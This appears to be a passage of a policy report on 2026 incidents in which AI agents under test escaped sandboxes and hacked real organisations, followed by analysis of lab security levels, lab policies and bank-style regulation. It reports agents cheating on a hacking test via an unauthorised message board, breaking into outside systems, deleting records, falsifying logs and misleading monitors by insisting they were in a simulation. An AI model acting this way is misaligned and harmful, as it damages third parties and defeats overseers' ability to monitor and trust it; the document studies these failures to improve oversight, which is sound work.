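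The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored. Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they did not examine how the company had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. The public account of OpenAI's security failures therefore comes mostly from the company itself, though it is easier to believe because it is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses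 that the company missed several warnings and that the agents also entered other outside systems.

Hugging Face could repair most of the damage. It replaced the exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the attack to the police. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, which other developers build on. But OpenAI's agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not remove any copies people had already made.

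After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its own models had broken into three organisations. All three breaches happened in tests built by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several labs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model broke into the real company. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company it had not been targeting.

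Anthropic soon revised its first account. A later assessment added a fourth breach, from January, that the original search had missed. It also disclosed that the model in the shared-name case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July Anthropic had called the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it now attributes them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but if it had stopped looking, outsiders would not have known that the first account was incomplete.

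Meta confirmed a similar breach on 5 August and blamed a mistake by Irregular (Shepparton News, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*). A source told the journalist Mann that Meta's model had also changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that, as of August, Meta had neither confirmed those changes nor published a full report.

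Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper reported it. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes a Google executive as saying that the model stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not announced the breaches because its safety checks had worked. That explanation is hard to accept, because the model stopped only after it had got in, and in one case it had guessed a password.

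Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures by the company's customers to a single test scenario. A bank regulator would recognise the problem, since several firms had relied on one supplier and its mistake affected them all.

The labs missed different security measures, though none of the measures is exotic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes could reach a service that was connected to the internet | Internet access left open by mistake | Internet access left open by mistake |
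| Monitoring | Existing monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on these tests | Mostly automated checks of a sample of records, after the fact | Little public detail |
| Supplier control | OpenAI ran the tests itself | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection | Same contractor, same fault |
| Notification | Told Hugging Face once it made the connection on 20 July | Told the victims on 27 July, three days after finding the breaches | Google told the three companies, but not the public until September |

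Anthropic and OpenAI told the victims within days of finding out. The long delays came before that, when nobody had noticed anything wrong. Legal notification deadlines usually run from the day a firm discovers a breach, so they would not have helped much here. Public disclosure helped, because Anthropic started its search only after reading about OpenAI's incident. If OpenAI had followed Google's reasoning and told only those affected, Anthropic's victims might have waited much longer to be told.

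### Whether bank and cloud rules fit

The breaches support an objection to borrowing rules from banks and cloud providers. Those rules are mostly meant to keep intruders out and services running, but in these breaches the labs' own models attacked other people.

Irregular points out that most security systems protect the organisation that runs them, and that few tools exist to protect third parties from an automated insider with hacking skills. Monitoring a hacking test is also unusually difficult, because the model is supposed to attack things and ordinary alarms flag nearly everything it does. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

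A model's own reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the record of the malicious package, and some of them would have missed it because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

Some of the most useful precautions for an AI lab, such as checking that a test is solvable, have no equivalent in bank security rules. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A solvability check might therefore have prevented much of the trouble.

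Bank regulation is less inward-looking than the objection implies. Banks have to monitor their customers' payments for money laundering and report suspicious ones, even though the victims of the underlying crimes are usually strangers to the bank. So regulators already make banks responsible for some harm to outsiders, though not through information security rules.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argues more practically that established security practice would have prevented much of what happened. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face breach. It recommends isolating whatever runs code, limiting what each credential can access and monitoring automated accounts. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

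This reply holds up well for the tests Irregular built. Anthropic believes its breaches would not have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as planned. Irregular agrees that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such cases, though it warns that this may change as models improve. Both companies have reasons to prefer an explanation that makes the problem sound fixable, but the facts support them, because the models did not have to get past any barrier to go online.

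A lab can't isolate a model from the internet during a test that needs internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. For those tests, a lab has to rely on clear limits and on monitoring that can stop the model in time.

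OpenAI's case fits the Foundation's argument less well. The company had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, so an inspector who visited in June might well have certified the sandbox. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also contrasts OpenAI's case with the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic.

But ordinary security practice relies on more than one barrier. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent use the message board and other agents getting online. The people who handled the July crash did not know how significant this was. If the team had raised the alarm, the company would have had six weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate deserves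 some caution, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors. The missed warning is better evidence, because raising the alarm would have required no new technology, only a rule about whom to tell.

The lesson from Barings, that a trader should not keep the only record of his own trades, also applies to these agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

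Established practice would probably have prevented the breaches in Irregular's tests and would have had a good chance of stopping OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face. But bank or cloud rules would not necessarily have made the labs adopt it in the right places. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The models attacked real companies from test machines that had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or to customer data, so a rule that ranked machines by the data they held would have put these near the bottom.

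Rules for labs would therefore have to cover the systems a model can reach as well as theft. In an August letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for evaluations of the most capable models. The labs have already adopted some such measures. Anthropic lets some outside testers use its pre-release models without the usual hacking safeguards, and has asked them to verify the isolation before every test and monitor the models continuously. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These changes are sensible, but they are voluntary, and the companies could relax them without outside approval.

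## How secure AI labs are now and what they must already do

The labs tightened their security after the breaches of 2026, but outsiders can't tell from that which attackers the labs could now stop. The usual yardstick is RAND's scale for protecting model weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI field, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. Each of the scale's five levels adds the measures a lab needs against a stronger kind of attacker and keeps everything from the levels below.

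### RAND's five levels

SL1 should stop amateurs, such as hobbyists and people who try the same attack on thousands of targets in the hope that it works on one. A company gets much of this protection by using a reputable cloud provider, giving staff only the access they need and asking for a second proof of identity at login. RAND thinks SL1 reliably stops only the least capable attackers.

SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort and move on if that fails. A lab at SL2 keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them, logs every sensitive use and pays outsiders to test its defences. Most of this is ordinary good practice, but applying it everywhere is hard. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a dishonest employee might still steal the weights.

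SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. At this level, staff can access the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and more than one person must approve the most sensitive actions. The lab sets traps for intruders, watches for suspicious behaviour by staff, and keeps two independent layers of security in case one fails.

SL4 should stop most routine operations by the world's leading state hackers, the best of whom can mount more than 100 such operations a year. A lab at this level no longer relies on software alone for its most important defences. For instance, it uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who has taken over every computer inside would still need 200 days to copy them, giving the lab time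 to notice. Customers can still get answers, because text takes up very little space. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and hardly got in the way, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Apart from the copies that serve customers, the model weights sit on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. If something breaks, the lab accepts a longer outage rather than plug in an outside device to repair it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

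The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislature that wrote "SL4" into law would therefore give legal force to what RAND offered as a starting point.

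RAND's estimates describe what each kind of attacker could do in 2024, and criminals now have much better AI to help them. SL3 means that a lab can keep out a criminal syndicate, so a lab that installed every SL3 measure two years ago and has added nothing since may no longer meet that level.

RAND's scale also covers only theft, not tampering, outages or misuse by customers. In 2026 several labs let their agents break into strangers' servers, and a lab could reach SL4 without preventing that. The scale also leaves out a lab's training methods, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for those.

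### A bank, a cloud provider and a lab on one scale

All five of RAND's security levels draw on US government standards, and a few of the standards used in the top three help to compare labs with other organisations. SL3 includes the measures, or equivalent ones, that the government expects of contractors holding sensitive but unclassified information (NIST SP 800-171). SL4 includes the High standard of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most secret intelligence.

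A lab at SL4 would meet FedRAMP High, but a cloud service that meets FedRAMP High is not necessarily at SL4, because SL4 has a long list of other requirements, including the hardware limits on outgoing data and four independent layers of security. RAND stresses that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. For example, an excellent firewall does not protect a lab if a spy can bribe one of its engineers.

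RAND does not say where banks or cloud providers fall on its scale, so any placement is inference. A cloud service with FedRAMP High approval has at least one of the SL4 measures and probably most of the SL3 ones, so it would fall between the two levels. The approval covers only that service, not everything else the provider runs. A large bank must withstand organised criminals and dishonest staff, the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, so a well-run one is probably near SL3. A small bank may well be lower.

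The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes AI labs' security as roughly equivalent to SL3, though this is an outsider's judgement and not the result of a published test. If the placements of labs and banks are roughly right, requiring labs to be as secure as a large bank might add little to the protection they already have.

Matching a power company's security might not be enough either. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the requirements on those sectors do not reliably protect them against foreign states. If the hazard argument means labs must stop state hackers, they need stronger protection than any of these industries reliably has.

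### The push for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is trying to make the top level achievable. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the group aims to let US labs reach SL5 "within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, one of its two leaders, said the group had about 40 people from across the industry and wanted labs to have that option within three years. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* gives the same date, 2028, for a stronger goal, making it likelier that labs are protected against attacks by states.

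Having the option to reach SL5 doesn't protect a model until the lab uses it. If the lab waits until tests show that a new model is dangerous, the model will spend three to six months under weaker protection. The option would still be a big improvement, because RAND expected some of the necessary changes, such as rethinking how data centres are built, to take years, and the task force wants to get most of that work done in advance.

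In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues released the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for AI data centres that they intend to keep updating. The task force thinks that, without a special effort, labs will probably automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5. This matters because a hostile state would gain far more from stealing a model that could do a research team's work than from stealing one that could only answer questions.

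### What the labs promise

The largest labs publish policies in which they promise stronger security once a model is capable enough to be dangerous in some specified way. Each lab writes its own policy, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the policy later.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts with models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models, which include filters against misuse and security controls. ASL-3 is different from RAND's similarly named SL3. In May 2025, according to the policy's list of revisions, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to cover. Insiders are among the main threats that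 SL3 should stop.

The next threshold is a model that could replace the few specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic says the whole industry should then have roughly SL4 security, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, it promises to pursue ambitious security research projects and keep records of all critical development work, which AI will search for threats. The research might produce SL4 security or better, but Anthropic could keep its promise without reaching that level. The company describes the goals in its separate security roadmap as "not hard commitments".

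Anthropic's reason is that if one lab stopped to strengthen its defences while its competitors carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace of development. It promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant labs are doing so too. A critic might call this reasoning a convenient excuse, but it is also a good argument for rules that bind every lab. Anthropic thinks having third parties oversee all the leading labs is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

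OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The hazard argument supports this approach. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

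*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, pointed out that the framework required security controls for High capability but that OpenAI had not yet specified what Critical capability would require. This mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for hacking. In September the company concluded that it was. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI had by then paused its largest planned training run of one kind, tightened network access across its research systems and begun preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI was therefore still revising its safeguards when it already had a model that might need the strongest ones.

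Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about SL2 for models that give significant help with biological attacks or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate that research. Its recommendation for biological weapons is well below the SL4 that Anthropic recommends at its higher threshold, although the two companies define their thresholds differently.

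In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises to restrict access to its riskiest models and protect them from theft. At the highest level of risk, Meta would also stop development, but it promises protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The word "commercially" leaves Meta room to reject a measure because it costs too much. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could already stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

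### What outsiders have confirmed

Outsiders have confirmed very little of this. Anthropic is a good example because it has published more than most. In October 2024 it described the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, with a colleague's approval, and the company would sweep its premises for listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Many of these controls closely resemble RAND's SL3 measures. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that ASL-3 was in place for Claude Opus 4. These documents are Anthropic's plan and its own report that it carried out the plan, and neither shows that an independent team tried to steal the weights and failed.

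Self-reports still have some value, especially when they are unflattering. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. But a company can admit only the failures it knows about, and Anthropic's first count of the 2026 breaches missed one.

Outside assessments mostly judge what the labs have published. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no lab better than a C+ in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, but its graders worked largely from public documents and the companies' questionnaire answers, so they could judge whether a lab had a sensible security policy but not whether its defenses would stop an intruder. The three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in August had much better access, but they were studying why its agents attacked Hugging Face, not how well it protects its model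 weights.

The claim that labs are at about SL3 on RAND's scale is currently based on their own accounts and outsiders' impressions. The 2026 breaches are firmer evidence, but they concern the isolation of test machines, which the scale does not measure. Anthropic now intends to have independent experts review its reports on its models' risks, which could eventually provide better evidence.

### The White House Accord

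On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an independent outsider assess them, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that any problems are fixed.

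The Accord's main addition is the promise of outside assessment, because all the leading US labs have now made it, including those whose own policies cover security least. But the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves, and until they agree on them, each lab can choose its own assessor and testing method.

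The Accord also covers only part of what a lab has to guard. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of its wording. The companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is clearly a response to the summer's breaches. But the four promises don't include protecting weights from theft. A lab could fulfil all of them and still keep its weights where several hundred employees can copy them. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law later.

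### A duty to publish and a duty to reach a level

A law can require a lab to publish a security policy and follow it, or to reach a certain level of security. A lab can comply with one kind of law and violate the other. Suppose Lab A promises SL2 and achieves it, while Lab B promises SL4 but only reaches SL3. Lab B would violate the first kind of law but satisfy one that required SL3, and Lab A would do the reverse.

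| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | SL2 | SL4 |
| Achieves | SL2 | SL3 |
| Duty to publish a policy and follow it | Complies | In breach |
| Duty to reach SL3 | In breach | Complies |

Lab B is harder to steal from, but only Lab B has broken the publication law, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less in future.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure and sets no minimum level of security. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or taking model weights it has not published, including those of models on sale. The company must follow its framework and must not make materially misleading statements about whether it does.

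Requiring labs to publish their security policies still makes them more accountable. Before SB 53, a lab could quietly drop its policy, and now California's attorney general can sue a large lab that ignores its own. Customers and journalists can also compare the policies and embarrass the lab with the weakest one. But they can only compare what the labs choose to describe, and no lab will publish its defences in detail. In May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match SB 53 and the EU's rules (OpenAI, 2026). It has sections on managing security risks and reporting incidents to outside bodies. A court can hold a company to such a document, but the company still decides how strict its commitments are.

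SB 53's incident reporting rules also have a gap. A lab normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a lab's weights but had not yet used them, the theft provision would not require a report, even though a warning would be most useful then.

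New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee these developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. This is the most direct link so far between labs and bank regulators, although the office will start with a law that mainly requires disclosure, not a rulebook like the one banks must follow.

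Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which Tam describes, so outsiders would not have to wait for a scandal to learn whether labs comply. But an auditor who measures Lab A against its own policy will only confirm that it achieved SL2, as promised, and the audit would not require Lab A to promise stronger security.

### The EU's requirement of adequate protection

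The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a specific level of security. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Publishing a weak policy and following it is not enough, because the protection itself has to be adequate. But the Act does not specify which attackers adequate protection should stop.

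Labs that sign a voluntary Code of Practice must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers. An earlier draft named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version doesn't mention RAND's levels, which gives labs more room to argue about what is enough. However, the Code also requires signatories to have a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, a term it defines as going beyond best practice (METR, 2025).

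Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The EU's rules are also stricter about incidents. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches explicitly include the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

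| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Security duty | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Time to report | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure (Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
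| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The attorney general, who can sue | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

For a large company, the EU's penalty is far higher than California's. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* confirms that inadequate security can lead to the EU's 3% fine, which would be up to €600 million for a lab with a turnover of €20 billion. A single $1 million fine in California would hardly change the decision of the lab in the earlier example, which saves $40 million a year by leaving out a security measure. California could also fine the lab for this only if the lab had promised to take the measure.

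### The EU's requests to labs

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with it, describes the Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

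Some of the requests asked how labs protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent experts evaluate the models, and how labs monitor how the models are used. Others dealt with copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 companies often mentioned in news reports refers to the copyright requests, not the security ones.

In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests from the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says that these concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches of three organisations. The Office had found the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. An ordinary reader could have reached the same conclusion but, unlike the Office,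 could not have demanded more.

So far the requests have produced answers for the Commission but little for anyone else. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which cautions that a request does not establish a breach. It seems not to have made any finding or imposed any fine by early December.

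The Commission can go further if the answers do not satisfy it. The AI Office may evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and it is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These facilities would eventually let it check some of what labs say about their models, but testing a model's behaviour would not reveal who can copy its weights. The Commission would still need evidence from inside the lab for that.

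Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, though a company may do that as a precaution without conceding that it had to. If the exemption applies, the EU could fine a lab for poorly securing a commercial model but might have no power to act when a research model breaks into another company during a test.

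## Supervision in the manner of banks

Some of the examiners who supervise large American banks work inside the banks all year, so a regulator can usually ask someone on site how a bank protects its systems. The examiners can inspect those systems before anything goes wrong and order the bank to fix problems they find. The European Commission, by contrast, has to write to an AI lab to find out how it protects its models. Several proposals would put examiners inside AI labs, as regulators do at banks.

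### How examiners supervise a large bank

Supervision starts with a named person who answers for security. In Britain, a large bank must name a senior manager responsible for its technology, and regulators can penalise that manager personally. When the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not access their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready. His fine was small for a senior banker, but it makes it hard for the next one to deny responsibility for security.

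Examiners then check what the managers tell them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keep standing teams for the largest banks, and the law requires a full on-site examination of every large bank at least once a year. Examiners read internal audit reports and interview engineers. They also test samples, for example by picking 50 people who stopped working at the bank last year and checking that it closed all of their accounts.

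If the examiners find a weakness, they tell the bank privately. A serious one becomes a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's managers must fix and its board must follow up. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that examiners can raise concerns about a bank's AI controls without issuing a matter requiring attention, because issuing one depends on the agency's standards for legal violations and unsafe practices. The bank may not publish the findings, even to reassure its investors. Of the two reasons for this secrecy, keeping a list of weaknesses away from attackers also applies to an AI lab, but avoiding a run by frightened depositors does not.

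If the bank does not fix the problem, or the problem is bad enough, the regulator can issue a formal order, usually in public, and impose a fine. In 2019 a hacker took the data of about 100 million Americans from Capital One. The OCC fined the bank $80 million the next year and ordered it to repair its controls. It found that Capital One had moved systems to the cloud without properly assessing the risks, and that the board had not held managers to account over some concerns raised by the bank's auditors. The order probably mattered more than the fine, because it required the bank to submit its repair plans to the regulator. In extreme cases regulators can also remove executives or close a bank.

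In the earlier example, a lab's on-site inspector reports that several hundred employees can copy the weights, and the managers postpone the fixes until after the next release. A bank examiner in her position would set a deadline for the fixes. If the managers missed it, her agency could order the fixes and fine the lab without having to show that a theft had occurred.

### What the rules require

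Examiners also enforce written rules. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, Part 500, is unusually specific. It applies to firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services, including insurers and many banks but not the national banks that the OCC oversees. Each firm must appoint a chief information security officer, who reports to the board at least once a year. It must test its defences every year by trying to break in, encrypt sensitive data and ask for a second proof of identity at login. The largest firms must also commission independent audits.

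Every April, a firm's most senior executive and its security chief must sign a statement that the firm materially complied in the previous year, or that identifies where it did not and when it will. New York's new office for AI developers will be part of the department that receives these statements, but it will have no comparable list of security measures to enforce.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It makes the board ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. A bank must send the authorities a first notice within four hours of deciding that an intrusion is major, an update within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the update. The first notice can contain little detail, because it is meant to let the authorities warn other banks while the attack may still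 be spreading.

| | Deadline | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rule | 36 hours after the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | Serious disruption to the bank's business, or a likelihood of it |
| New York's Part 500 | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying an extortionist | Likely material harm to normal operations, ransomware in an important system, or an incident the firm must report to another authority |
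| DORA | Four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovering it | Several criteria, including a break-in to critical services that may lead to loss of data |

All of these deadlines are shorter than the 15 days that California normally gives labs. But a legislature that copied the US federal rule word for word would fail to cover the worst security breach a lab can suffer, the theft of its model weights. A spy can copy the weights without disrupting the lab's service, so the theft would not trigger the 36-hour deadline. (American banks must report thefts of customers' data under separate guidance.) DORA's criteria would fit a lab better.

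### A threat-led test

A threat-led test is a staged attack on a firm's live systems that imitates the people most likely to attack it. The Bank of England launched its version, CBEST, in 2014. DORA requires financial firms selected by authorities to run such tests, normally at least every three years.

Suppose a regulator asks a bank to test the system it uses for large payments. The bank picks a handful of people to run the test, and they tell nobody else, so the security staff believe any attack they see is real. An outside company spends some weeks finding out who would want to rob this bank and how. It discovers that a payments engineer has described the bank's software in detail on a networking site, and writes a scenario in which a criminal gang targets him.

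A team of hired hackers then carries out the scenario. They send the engineer a convincing email, take over his laptop and look for a way into the payment system. Under DORA this stage lasts at least 12 weeks, because real intruders are patient. If the hackers get stuck, the organisers can give them a login that a gang with more time might have obtained, and this help is recorded in the report. When the hackers reach the payment system, they take a screenshot to prove that they could have sent money.

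After the attack, the hackers and the security staff review it together step by step to see which alarms did not go off. The bank writes a plan to fix what went wrong, and its supervisors follow up on the plan. The test has no pass mark, and a bank that catches the hackers on the second day may still learn a good deal by letting them continue.

A test like this would suit AI labs rather well. The hackers' target would be the weights, and they could prove success by moving a worthless file of the same size out of the lab's network. If they could not do this in 12 weeks, outsiders would have independent evidence of the lab's security, which they now lack. But hired hackers are not allowed to bribe or blackmail anyone, and they do not have a foreign intelligence service's budget. A test could therefore support a claim that a lab has reached SL3 much better than a claim that it has reached SL5.

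A lab would also need to test whether its own agents can get out. Tests under CBEST and DORA simulate somebody trying to get in, but the breaches of 2026 came from the labs' own agents escaping. Testers could start inside one of the lab's sandboxes, with the permissions an agent would have, and try to reach the internet before anyone notices. OpenAI's agents did roughly this from May to July, but hired testers would have told the company about the route they found.

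### How supervision reaches suppliers

Banks can hand important work to companies that bank regulators do not supervise. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank did it on its own premises. Congress had cheque sorting and bookkeeping in mind, but the Act also covers "similar functions", and regulators have long applied it to data processing. They could probably use it to examine a lab whose model processes loan applications for a bank, but they would have a much weaker claim to inspect the lab's research.

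American examiners can also influence labs through the banks they supervise. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists what examiners may consider when a bank uses AI agents, including whether the bank can suspend an agent, reverse harmful actions and reconstruct what it did. A bank that needs a lab's records to do this will have to secure access to them in its contract.

In the EU, DORA lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical. One of the three leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the lead authority can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For a lab with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €550,000 a day, or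 roughly €100 million over six months. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can then, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier. The authorities had designated 19 suppliers by July 2026, according to National Law Review. Their November 2025 list includes the biggest cloud companies but no company that is mainly an AI lab.

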